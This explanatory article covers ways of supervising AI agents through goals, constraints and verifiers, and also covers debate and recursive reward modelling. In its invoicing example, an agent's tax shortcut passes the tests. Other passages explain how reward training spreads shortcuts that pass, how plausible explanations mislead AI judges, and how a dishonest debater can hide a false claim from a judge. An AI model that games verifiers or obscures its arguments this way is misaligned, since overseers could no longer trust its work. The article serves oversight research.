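# Supervising an AI system's goals and checks instead of approving its outputs

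## What it means to supervise goals and checks instead of outputs

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through many actions, such as running commands or editing files. The familiar way to supervise one is *output approval*, where a person accepts or rejects each action or each finished piece of work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that people cannot approve every action once the chains of actions grow long and complex. One response is *upstream control*, in which people decide the agent's purpose, its limits and the test its work must pass, instead of approving individual outputs.

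Another response, *scalable oversight*, keeps people judging the work and uses AI to help them judge what they could not judge alone. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a person or a weaker model judges. In recursive reward modelling, systems trained on human judgements help people judge harder work, and developers then repeat the step. Upstream control gives up more human review than these methods do, since no person looks at most of the outputs. This raises the question of whether people who work this way still control the result or have only nominal control while the AI makes the decisions.

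### An agent speeds up an invoicing program

Suppose a company's monthly billing program takes six hours to run. A manager asks an agent to make it faster. In 400 actions, the agent reads the code, times each step, rewrites the slow parts, runs tests and undoes the changes that break something.

Under output approval, the manager sees a prompt for each action. Most are trivial, such as a request to list the files in a folder, but a few matter a great deal, such as a request to replace the function that calculates sales tax. At thirty seconds a prompt, the manager spends three hours and twenty minutes on approvals, yet thirty seconds is far too little time to review the tax function. The manager could instead wait and approve the finished program, which means one decision about several thousand changed lines. Either way, the manager says yes or no to something the agent has already chosen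 to propose. The level of approval also affects which errors the manager can catch. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong value in a low-level command.

Under upstream control the manager writes three things before the agent starts.

| What the manager writes | In the invoicing case | What it leaves to the agent |
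|---|---|---|
| *Mandate*: the goal, the agent's powers and what counts as finished | Bring the monthly run under one hour; change the program's code and nothing else; stop when the tests pass | Which parts to rewrite, and how |
| *Constraints*: limits that hold whatever the goal | Never delete a customer record; never send an invoice to a real customer | Anything the limits do not mention |
| *Verifier*: whatever decides whether work passes | The new program must reproduce 5,000 past invoices to the cent | How the program treats any case unlike those 5,000 |

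The verifier here is a test suite, but it could also be a proof checker, a scoring model or a written standard that a model applies. Any of these can be wrong. Suppose the old program looked up the tax rate for every invoice line, and the agent saves time by looking it up once per customer. The new program passes because the 5,000 past invoices all come from months in which no rate changed. In the first month with a mid-month change, it bills some customers the wrong amount. This is an *accepted error*, meaning wrong work that the verifier passes. Output approval might have caught it if the manager had read that one edit among 400 and remembered that tax rates can change mid-month.

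The manager still has to do the work of checking. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) describes this work as moving to before and after the run. Beforehand, someone must decide the scope of the agent's authority and which actions need confirmation. Afterwards, someone must validate the result and repair what went wrong. Upstream control relies mostly on the decisions made before the run.

A verifier's score can also be used to train a model, in which case a bad verifier does more harm. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the model makes several attempts at a task, a program scores each one (often 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail), and training makes attempts like the passing ones more likely. A simple version weights each attempt by its score minus the group's average. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so training pushes towards each passing attempt with a weight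 of 0.75 and away from each failing one with a weight of 0.25. No person needs to read the attempts. A tax shortcut that passes earns the same score as a sound rewrite, so training makes shortcuts of that kind more common.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Writers on AI oversight often describe a person as in the loop, on the loop or in command, which *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) lists among the traditional models of oversight. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define the first two by the person's causal role. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a result without them, and on the loop if it runs by default without them but they can stop it, change it or override its result. The two can look much alike on a screen. An in-the-loop prompt waits for a manager's approval, so the work stops if the manager is away. An on-the-loop prompt might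 give the manager sixty seconds to object, after which the agent goes ahead even if the manager never saw the prompt.

"In command" is a looser term. Roughly, a person in command decides what the system is for, what limits it must follow and whether it runs at all. The closest careful account is Baum and Laux's description of the anticipatory mode, in which a person sets limits and permissions before the system operates. They count this as being on the loop only if the person can inspect how the system behaves in use and revise the limits. If nobody can revisit a choice, it is ordinary design. Their example is emergency braking in a self-driving car, which happens too fast for anyone to correct, though a person can still adjust the sensitivity that triggers it.

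One manager can hold all these positions at once. In the invoicing case, the manager is in command through the mandate, in the loop if the agent must ask before it accesses the live customer database, and on the loop while watching the agent's log.

That last position is weaker than it looks, for reasons Bainbridge (1983) gave in *Ironies of Automation*, drawing on process plants and flight decks. Studies of vigilance had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the source instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A worse difficulty is that the operator has to check an automatic controller that was installed because it does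 the job better than the operator. When the computer weighs more factors faster than a person can, the person cannot confirm in real time that it follows its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. Much the same seems to happen at the approval gate, where usage records from coding agents show people approving nearly every prompt. Bainbridge's argument is also a problem for upstream control. She held that useful knowledge of a process develops only through use and feedback, so a manager who has not touched the invoicing program for three years is badly placed to write its tests.

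### What effective oversight requires

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and identify four conditions a person needs in order to do so. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues (2025) give the same four in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers.

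*Epistemic access* means that the person knows enough about the situation, the risk and the action that would reduce it. Under output approval, the manager has to understand the tax edit when it appears, which takes a programmer's knowledge. Under upstream control, the manager has to know beforehand that tax rates can change mid-month and that none of the 5,000 invoices come from such a month. That is partly an accountant's knowledge, and a manager may well have it, but only if somebody thinks to ask about mid-month changes.

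*Causal power* means the person can make a relevant difference. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. The constraint against deleting customer records gives the manager real power if the agent's account has no permission to delete. If the constraint is just a sentence in the agent's instructions, it works only as long as the agent complies.

*Self-control* means that the person can decide on a course of action and follow it through, which includes keeping their attention on the job. Upstream control helps most with self-control, because reviewing three documents in one morning takes far less attention than answering 400 prompts.

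*Fitting intentions* means that the person wants to reduce the risk. A manager whose bonus depends on speed may click through the prompts, and may just as easily write a test suite that checks too little. Changing the form of supervision doesn't fix this, and with upstream control one careless decision affects all 400 actions. Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together suffice for moral responsibility, so on their view effectiveness equals moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

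*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes a different standard, which comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. It sets two necessary conditions for a system to be under meaningful human control. The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts around it, so that if those reasons or facts had been different, the system would have behaved differently. The paper illustrates failure with an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was sorting by snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The invoicing tests have the same flaw. The manager's reason is that customers should pay what they owe, and matching old invoices is a proxy for that only until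 a tax rate changes.

The *tracing* condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility for its use to the commanders, who accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same problem could arise with the invoicing program. The engineer who assembled the 5,000 invoices knows that they contain no rate change but assumes that the finance department will check. The finance manager signs for the result but assumes that the tests cover everything. Neither person satisfies the tracing condition, although both are competent.

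Neither condition requires the person to be close to the action in time or space. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject the view that an operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. They also reject the view that following an approved targeting procedure is enough, because a commander can follow the procedure without understanding the weapon. By this reasoning, upstream decisions can count as control, but having the right documents does not show that they do.

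*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that decisions made in advance can address problems that watching single actions would miss. In its example, an agent manages a research leader's correspondence. The agent has a good reason for declining each meeting, such as a taken slot or a peripheral topic. Over a week, though, it mostly turns down students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The leader would reject this pattern, but she can't see it in any single refusal. Her commitment to her students is a "distal" reason, meaning one remote from any single action, and the agent can respond to it only if she has put it in writing before the agent starts.

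Economists have modelled a split between *formal authority*, the recognised right to decide, and *real authority*, actual influence over what is decided. Real authority may lie with whoever holds the information. Suppose the manager is short of time and asks the agent to draft the test suite, then skims it and signs. The manager still has the right to decide what passes, but in practice the agent has chosen which 5,000 invoices are in the test.

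### The dispute over "oversight" and "control"

Whether the manager's three documents amount to oversight depends partly on how the word is defined. Langer and colleagues define human oversight as monitoring and intervening, "typically at runtime" (while the system operates). Their working group on definitions says that training, design and organisational conditions enable oversight but are not part of it. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) likewise notes that the term, in its narrower sense, usually refers to people who oversee a system while it runs. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) instead distinguish *control*, which is operational and happens before or during a system's operation, from *oversight*, which belongs to governance or comes after the fact. By their definitions, the tests and permissions are control, and the manager's reading of the log the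 next morning is oversight. Under both usages, upstream control alone, with nobody looking at the run or its results, is not oversight.

Others define oversight more broadly. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) also require monitoring and intervention, but they add slower layers to the real-time one. In the systemic layer, a person watches performance over many tasks, perhaps for weeks, and then retrains or redesigns the system. A manager who sees the wrong tax bills and adds months with rate changes to the tests is overseeing the agent in this sense. Baum and colleagues count setting goals and limits as oversight, provided the person inspects what the agent did and revises those goals and limits for the next run.

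Approving outputs is not enough to count as oversight under the stricter usage either. Baum and Laux hold that someone who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without judgement, is in the loop but is not an overseer. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts the same position. The choice of words matters legally because Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. It matters less for judging the invoicing case. A manager who writes the documents and never returns fails on all of these accounts, as does one who clicks through 400 prompts unread. The accounts disagree about the manager who comes back, reads and revises, but mainly about what to call that work.

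One disagreement remains whatever terms are used. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list an agent's possible actions and failures in advance, that reviewing outputs misses errors, and that people therefore have to assess an agent while it is working. Baum and colleagues accept part of this. They concede that written goals and inspection records can turn into "oversight theatre", and they want the advance terms to include escalation triggers, which are conditions under which the agent must stop and ask. In the invoicing case, one line telling the agent to ask before changing anything that calculates tax would be enough. The manager would then see the dangerous edit among perhaps five prompts instead of 400, but only if the manager had thought of tax when setting the terms.

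## The proposals and the models behind them

Proposals for supervising an AI system's goals and checks come from software engineers, researchers who work on mathematical proof, and groups that write guidance on AI agents. The proposals differ on how much of the finished work a person should still look at. In *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, Gholinejad (2026) makes the fullest case that people should stop reading most of that work, and supports it with a small mathematical model.

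An agent counts as "superintelligent" there if it produces work that a project's own engineers could not produce, or could not check line by line in the time they have. An agent no more skilled than its reviewers can therefore qualify on speed alone.

### Who can still check a change

Gholinejad sorts software work into three regimes by who can verify a change. In the *assisted* regime, a person writes or closely reads every change and understands it at least as well as its author. In the *delegated* regime, an agent writes and a person reads every change, which works only while the agent produces no more than people can read. Gholinejad thinks most current practice is delegated. In the *superseded* regime, the agent produces more than people can read, or readers can no longer judge a change even after reading it. A single project can mix regimes. For example, engineers might still read each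 pricing rule but no longer be able to follow a reorganisation of the database.

A team can stay in the delegated regime by capping the agent's output, but it loses the extra work the agent could have done. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, defends such a cap for patent offices, courts and peer review, where anyone can submit material and no mechanical test can settle whether it is right. Reviewers can only really review every submission if the number of submissions multiplied by the time each one needs stays within the time they have. If that load grows by 30% a year, doubling a fixed staff of reviewers delays the overload by only 2.6 years. Naito leaves out fields where a machine can check the work, so the two proposals mostly apply to different fields. They conflict on verifiers, because Naito holds that a person who approves work on the word of an unverified verifier "certifies what has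 not been reviewed".

For teams that refuse the cap, Gholinejad would have people verify the project's written record and leave the changes to an automatic check against it. The record holds decisions, with the reasons for them, and contracts, which state what each part of a program guarantees to the other parts. This knowledge is not in the code. An agent can see that the invoicing program looks up the tax rate for every line, but not that somebody chose this because rates can change mid-month. Tests may not capture it either. In one of Gholinejad's invented scenarios, a project has rejected storing a price on the customer's device. Months later, an agent told to make the program faster stores the price there. The change is quick and passes its tests. A check against the record finds the old decision, and people then either withdraw the change or replace the decision with a new one that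 explains why the old reason no longer holds.

People would keep five jobs: accepting and replacing decisions, approving any new contract that breaks the old one, approving each edit to the record, rechecking claims whose sources have changed, and answering open questions before work begins. Gholinejad holds that these jobs should stay the same however capable the agents become, and that only the effort of doing them should fall.

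### A model of what escapes review

The model counts the changes that rest on a *stale* record, meaning one whose source has changed since anyone last verified it, and that get past review:

E = r[1 − (1 − s)^k](1 − ρd), with ρ = min(1, c/r)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| E | Changes per week that rest on a stale record and escape review | To be worked out |
| r | Changes the agent makes per week | 100, 200 or 1,000 |
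| k | Records each change relies on | 5 |
| s | Probability that any one record is stale | 0.05 |
| c | Changes people can read per week | 100 |
| ρ | Share of changes that people read | 1, 0.5 or 0.1 |
| d | Probability that a reader catches a change that rests on a stale record | 0.8 |

Each record is current with probability 0.95, so all five are current with probability 0.95^5, or about 0.774. The other 22.6% of changes rely on at least one stale record. Multiplying by r gives the number of these changes per week, and the last bracket removes the ones that readers catch.

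| Changes per week | Rest on a stale record | Readers catch | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22.6 | 18.1 | 4.5 |
| 200 | 45.2 | 18.1 | 27.1 |
| 1,000 | 226.2 | 18.1 | 208.1 |

The third column never moves. Readers get through 100 changes a week whatever the agent does, so everything above that number goes out unread.

Gholinejad proposes two remedies. The first is a mechanical *gate* that runs on every change, which sets ρ to 1, and catches a share g of the changes that rest on stale records. At 1,000 changes a week, a g of 0.9 reduces the number that escape from 208 to about 23. The second, *decay control*, looks for stale records before an agent uses them. If it lowers s from 0.05 to 0.01, about 45 changes a week escape with human readers alone, and about 5 with the gate as well.

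The case for a gate does not depend on the 90% figure. At 1,000 changes a week, people read a tenth of the work and catch 80% of the relevant faults in that tenth, which is 8% of the total, so a gate does better if it catches more than 8%. At 100 changes a week, it would have to catch more than 80%. A gate only slows the growth in escapes. With g at 0.9, escapes climb back to 208 once the agent makes 9,200 changes a week. They also rise if more capable agents take on larger changes that draw on more records. Doubling k to 10 raises escapes with the gate from 23 to 40.

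E also counts exposure to stale records, not errors, since a stale record may still be true. Several of the model's other simplifications also affect the estimate, some raising it and others lowering it. If stale records cluster, fewer than 22.6% of changes will touch one. But the agent's own changes make other records stale, so s should rise with r, and Gholinejad concedes that the model understates the problem in this respect.

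The result depends most on the assumption that the gate has a current record to check against. The gate cannot recognise a stale record that nothing has flagged, so a change that agrees with such a record passes. If half of the changes that rest on stale records rest on unflagged ones, g cannot exceed 0.5, and at 1,000 changes a week at least 113 escape. If nobody wrote down why the invoicing program looks up the rate for each line, the gate has nothing to compare the shortcut with.

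In Gholinejad's own system, a plugin called OSTEON for the coding agent Claude Code, the decay check is an ordinary script, but the review gate is a procedure that the agent itself carries out. The value of g therefore depends partly on the agent under supervision. Gholinejad lists as an open question whether the gate still finds contradictions when a more capable agent argues persuasively for its change, the setting studied in research on debate. The released version also lacks a link that the model assumes. Its gate holds back a change when a record is too old, but it does not read the decay check's warning that a record's source has changed.

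### How stale are written records?

Gholinejad examined 452 of the most popular public code repositories on GitHub on 18 October 2026 to find out whether project instructions stop matching the code they describe. At least one file of instructions for coding agents was present in 220 of them (48.67%). Half of the files had not been updated for at least 48 days, and half had not been updated since at least 229 sets of changes ago in their repository.

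Gholinejad then looked up every file path that the instructions named. In the median instruction file that named any paths, 22% of them matched nothing in the repository. Excluding bare file names and paths that projects usually leave out of the repository lowered the figure to 9.5%. Some unmatched paths may point to files that the program creates later, so they are not necessarily wrong instructions. If instructions decayed gradually, files left unedited through more changes to the repository should have more unmatched paths, but the survey did not find this.

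None of this measures s. Gholinejad also cites Treude and Baltes, who used a more careful tool on agents' instruction files and found only 1.27% of 18,048 references stale. In the model, at 1,000 changes a week, human readers alone would let 57 through with s at 0.0127 and 654 with s at 0.22.

There is no evidence yet that the remedy works. Gholinejad reports no measured effect of OSTEON, and its development history is discouraging. Over 62 days, its designer made 58 commits (saved sets of changes) across six repositories. The part of the system that records lessons from each session ran for three days, then stopped. The repositories contain no decision records, and the designer never applied the gates or the decay check to the project itself. This is weak evidence about how a committed team would fare, but it suggests that keeping a record current takes effort that even the system's designer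 did not sustain.

### Guaranteed safe AI

An older design replaces the gate with a mathematical guarantee. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe system through three components. A *world model* describes how the system's surroundings behave. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* provides either a proof that the system meets the specification under the world model or a small upper bound on the probability, under that model, of a violation.

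For the invoicing program, the world model would cover customers, invoice lines and the dates on which tax rates change. The specification would require every line to carry the rate in force on its date. The verifier would have to prove this for every possible invoice, whereas the manager's test suite covered 5,000. The agent's shortcut of looking up the rate once per customer would fail verification only if the world model includes mid-month rate changes. If the world model's writer assumed that rates change only on the first of the month, the proof would succeed and the faulty program would ship with a certificate.

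The design partly addresses this. A world model need not be complete, but it should cover every effect that bears on the specification and, where possible, allow too much rather than too little. A cautious writer would let the rate change on any day, whatever the tax authority usually does. Some safe programs will then fail to get a proof, because the model includes events that never happen.

People would therefore approve the world model, the specification and, where the guarantee is a probability, the level of risk, but they would not read the program or the proof. This is safer than a gate run by the agent, because even a proof that is very hard to find can be easy to check. An untrusted AI system can search for the proof, and a small program that people have examined carefully can check it. People no longer have to trust the agent's account of its own work, but they do have to know whether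 the documents they approve describe the world correctly.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs a programme of this kind. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 statement of aims, Ammann writes that trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme therefore funds tools meant to show people the edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions in a specification. It also lists problems that no proof settles, such as whose view of acceptable risk a specification should express and how a regulator can know that a proof is about the system actually in use.

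The programme has changed course since its 2024 plan, which sought agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verified "gatekeeper". Ammann now considers timely international agreement less likely and has turned to making society more resilient, with cybersecurity first. ARIA also cancelled a planned area of machine-learning research and moved its £18 million to tools for modelling and proof. In an interview, ARIA (2025) said it did this because many of the AI capabilities the programme needed would probably arrive without a dedicated team. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the programme has £59 million in funding and is taking applications for cybersecurity work. It is due to end in late 2027.

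Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because it has a precedent. In an American military research programme, formally verified components, including the operating-system core seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, one of them a crewed helicopter. The effort of proof grew too quickly with the size of the system, but AI may now remove that obstacle. A tax rule or a hospital rota is harder to specify than an operating system's core, so success in cybersecurity would not show that the method would work for them.

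### Signed mandates

A mandate also has to define what the agent is allowed to do, which a proof about a program's behavior does not cover. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes listing the agent's powers in a digitally signed file. A separate program between the agent and its tools would enforce the limits, so they would not depend on the agent's compliance.

Each entry in the file names a tool, limits how the agent may use it and can add a quota, such as a maximum total of payments. It also assigns one of three classes. Under *auto* the action goes ahead, under *confirm* it waits for a person, and under *forbid* the enforcing program refuses it and logs the attempt. The program also refuses anything the file does not mention. No language model takes part in these decisions. An agent may pass powers to another agent, but it cannot widen them or change a *confirm* to an *auto*.

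The invoicing manager could mark edits to the code as *auto*, access to the live customer database as *confirm* and deletion of customer records as *forbid*. The signature records who decided that each class of action could run unattended, which helps with the tracing condition of meaningful human control. These limits would not prevent the tax shortcut, because the agent is allowed to edit the code. Racioppi acknowledges that the limits bound "*authority*, not *judgment*". The system is still under construction and has no results yet.

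### The outer loop and graduated approval

Other proposals move most decisions to an earlier stage but keep some approval of outputs. *Own the Outer Loop* (2026), by the software engineer Addy Osmani, gives the version closest to everyday practice. Under this scheme, agents run an inner loop, where they investigate a task, carry it out, verify the result and repeat. Engineers own an outer loop, where they set the constraints, decide how much output to sample, choose what evidence to keep for audit and answer for what goes into use.

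Before work ships, a person still decides whether to ship it, block it, narrow it or add a safeguard. They base the decision on evidence from the inner loop, such as test results and logs, and need not read every line. Under Gholinejad's classification, this is still the delegated regime because a person approves each package of evidence, so it reaches the same limit when packages arrive faster than anyone can weigh them. The decision also depends on what the inner loop reports. For the invoicing program, the person would see that 5,000 invoices matched but nothing about mid-month tax changes.

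In the Singapore Consensus's section on agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) recommend requiring human approval at chosen points. How closely people check an action should depend on how risky, sensitive and reversible it is. They cite Singapore's national framework, which calls for approval of high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything else the user has marked. People can relax these requirements as an agent proves reliable, giving it more autonomy.

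Reviewing an agent less once it has proved reliable addresses approval fatigue, the habit of accepting prompts without scrutiny. Bengio and colleagues report that AI companies themselves identify this habit as a weakness. But a good track record may not prove that an agent is reliable. An invoicing agent that uses the tax shortcut will have a spotless record in every month without a rate change, and it may have earned its freedom from review by the time a change comes. Any errors that a verifier accepts also count as successes in the record it collects. Bengio and colleagues limit their recommendations to agents that malfunction or that someone has compromised or misused. The controls do not deal with an agent that works exactly as built and pursues the wrong goal.

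### Whether checking disappears or moves

All these proposals are meant to save human attention. *When Agents Act Unwatched* objects that the work of checking shifts to other people, who may not be in a good position to do it, and comes to depend on permissions, logs, checkpoints and repairs. For example, even if a log records every action an agent took, a customer who never delegated anything to the agent and cannot see the log may have no way to dispute a bill.

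To see how much of this surrounding system the public record describes, the paper examined 63 documents on agents, 46 of them research papers.

| What the document had to describe | Documents that described it clearly |
|---|---|
| The tools through which the agent acts | 40 |
| Monitoring or records of its actions | 37 |
| A checkpoint before a consequential action | 6 |
| A validator independent of the agent | 4 |
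| A way to undo or repair harm | 2 |
| A way for people to challenge an action | 1 |

The contrast is large, but it covers only what the documents describe, and companies may have controls they do not publish. Many of the papers were about something else, one person did the main coding, and most documents mentioned checkpoints or validators without enough detail to be counted. The finding on independence is most relevant to upstream control. A validator that shares the agent's model, context and evidence can miss the same errors as the agent. OSTEON's agent-run gate has this risk.

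Gholinejad's proposal deliberately moves human checking from changes, which are many, to decisions, which are few and stable. Gholinejad considers the time governance takes to be the strongest objection to the idea, because teams will skip any check that takes a person minutes per change once changes come fast enough. The proposal therefore makes every per-change check mechanical and spends human time only on decisions. Ammann similarly hopes that a small team with good tools could steer and audit a much larger fleet of agents.

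The reply succeeds only if human work grows more slowly than the agents' output, and Gholinejad identifies where it may not. Each change an agent makes can alter a source that some record relies on, and each altered source can produce a warning for a person to resolve. Suppose that a warning takes ten minutes to resolve and the agent makes 1,000 changes a week. If 2% of changes produce a warning, resolving them takes three hours and twenty minutes a week. If 20% do, it takes 33 hours, and the person is back to approving a queue of items the agent generates. Nobody has measured which percentage is closer to the actual rate. Even the lower estimate holds only if the record contains the information a check needs, and there are proofs that some checks require information from outside the system.

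## Debate and recursive reward modelling

Debate and recursive reward modelling were both proposed in 2018 as ways to train AI systems on tasks that a person cannot judge alone. In both methods, a person still judges the outputs, with help from AI, and the person's verdict serves as the reward.

### How recursive reward modelling works

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, build on a simpler method. A user gives feedback on a system's behaviour, and a *reward model* learns to predict that feedback. The reward model then scores the system's attempts during training, so the user does not have to look at all of them. This stops working when the user cannot tell a good result from a bad one, or can tell only at great expense. One of their examples is a system that writes fantasy novels, where every verdict would mean reading a whole book. The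 recursive version would go like this:

1. The user rates small pieces of editorial help, such as plot summaries, spelling checks and notes on how the characters develop. A reward model learns from the ratings, and developers use it to train an assistant.
2. A second system writes a novel. The user reads the assistant's summary and notes, then rates the novel.
3. A second reward model learns from those ratings and scores the second system's further drafts.
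4. Developers move to a harder task, and the systems they have already trained help the user to judge it.

The loop depends on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. This is plausible for novels, since many readers can judge a book they could not write. Leike and colleagues concede that the assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, because a bare "no" gives the evaluator nothing to examine, but they expect it to hold if the user also asks for an explanation.

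Recent evidence makes that last step doubtful. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 AI judges. On average, they rejected wrong answers 12.7 percentage points less often when the answers came with a plausible explanation, and explanations written to persuade misled them no more than plain ones. Judges accepted more than a third of the answers they had called definitely incorrect once a plausible explanation was added, compared with only 10% when the added text gave the answer no support. Two of the judges became stricter, and people may react differently from AI judges, but an explanation can evidently make a judge more likely to accept an answer without making the answer easier to check.

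The user also has to divide the evaluation into parts that together cover everything. Leike and colleagues warn that the new system may do anything with an aspect that nobody assesses. In the invoicing case, suppose one helper reports on speed, another on code quality and a third on whether old invoices match. The shortcut that looks up each customer's tax rate once gets good reports from all three. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose how to divide the evaluation while another looks for aspects it leaves out.

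The user does a smaller share of the judging with each round. Leike and colleagues expect the user to leave more of the detail to systems that have earned trust, much as a company's senior managers rely on their subordinates' assessments. After enough rounds, the user's role looks much like upstream control. Leike and colleagues leave open whether a helper's small mistakes would grow into larger ones in the systems it helps to train.

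### Critiques of critiques

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether judging gets easier at each level of critique. They recruited 32 graduates. Some answered multiple-choice questions, others critiqued two of those answers by comparing them and giving their own verdict, and a further group compared two of the resulting critiques. In mathematics, accuracy rose from 66.3% for plain answers to 82.5% for critiques and 90.6% for critiques of critiques.

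However, a critique of critiques takes about as much effort as five separate answers, so the fair comparison is with a majority vote among five answers.

| Task | One answer | Majority vote, equal effort | Critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 55.8% | 60.9% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 81.8% | 90.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 79.7% | 84.4% |
| Figure reasoning | 65.0% | 78.1% | 79.7% |
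| Civil service questions | 69.7% | 83.6% | 85.9% |

Critiques of critiques did best on every task, but voting alone produced more than half of each improvement. On the civil service questions, critiques of critiques beat voting by one or two questions out of 64.

Wen and colleagues then asked the same people to judge AI models on harder questions, where the models outperformed them. In mathematics, people alone got 43.8% right and the stronger model got 63.3%. People who compared the model's answers reached 68.8%, and those who also saw its critiques reached 70.3%. Accuracy dropped to 65.6% when people also saw critiques of those critiques, although in English that level gave the best result. So people can be more accurate than the system they are judging, but extra levels of critique do not reliably help.

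AI models did worse as critics. Qwen2.5-14B arrived at the right answer 1.1% of the time when it compared two wrong answers and agreed 98.4% of the time when both were right, so a critic like this mostly repeats what it reads. By contrast, *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) found that critiques from a weaker model improved a stronger model's work. The weaker model only had to suggest a useful revision, not judge the whole task, but the gains depended heavily on the quality of the critiques.

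### The debate game

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei propose a game between two AI systems. Both see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, after which a human judge picks the winner. One side's gain is the other's loss. The judge's instructions might be as brief as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

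Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked where someone should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge sees only the line of argument that the debaters think decides the answer, not a full comparison of the two places. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because Bali was enough to beat Alaska.

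Debate depends on a claim by Irving and colleagues that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that holds, each debater's best strategy is to tell the truth convincingly, since the opponent will expose anything false.

They support the idea with complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replace the judge with a program, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question, q. In the formulas below, ∃x means "there is an x" and ∀y means "for every y".

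| Form of supervision | Formula | Problems it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| The judge answers alone | H(q) | P |
| One system offers x and the judge checks it | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| Alice states x and Bob replies with y | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| The number of turns can grow with the question | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | PSPACE |

In the third row, Alice wins if she can say something to which Bob has no successful reply. The last class, PSPACE, contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues prove that for any such problem there is a polynomial-time judge with which perfectly played debate gives the right answer.

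Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle a large claim. Suppose Alice claims to know the number of primes below 2²⁰, which is a little over a million. She must also say how many fall in each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to her total. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half-counts is wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after 20 splits only one number remains. The judge only has to check the addition and test whether that number is prime.

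The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge is a program that applies its rule without error. Human judges are prone to belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because they already believe its conclusion. Irving and colleagues think that debate works above some threshold of judging ability, but they do not know whether people reach it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) analyses a simpler case, in which a person questions one AI system, and it allows for human mistakes. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly, and somebody has to supply both rates for each application.

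Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. With random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of games if the liar had to name a false digit at the start and stick to it, and 74.4% otherwise. A second rule allowed the debaters to reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. This made it easy for the liar to pass off other digits as an 8 or a 9, probably because the honest debater could not point to a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

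### Obfuscated arguments

Debaters often have to break a large claim into smaller ones, and a dishonest debater can exploit this. Suppose Alice claims that the new invoicing program always bills correctly, and splits the claim into 1,000 smaller claims about its parts. One of them is false, but neither debater can work out which. Bob may be certain that the program is wrong, perhaps because he has seen a bad invoice, but the rules require him to challenge one of the smaller claims. He can only guess, so he will almost always pick a true one and lose. Beth Barnes described this *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020, after it arose unplanned in experiments.

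*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater needs only modest computation, even against an opponent with far more. However, the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that a person could judge. For a large program, that means fully documenting why every part works, which loses the efficiency of following a single line of argument.

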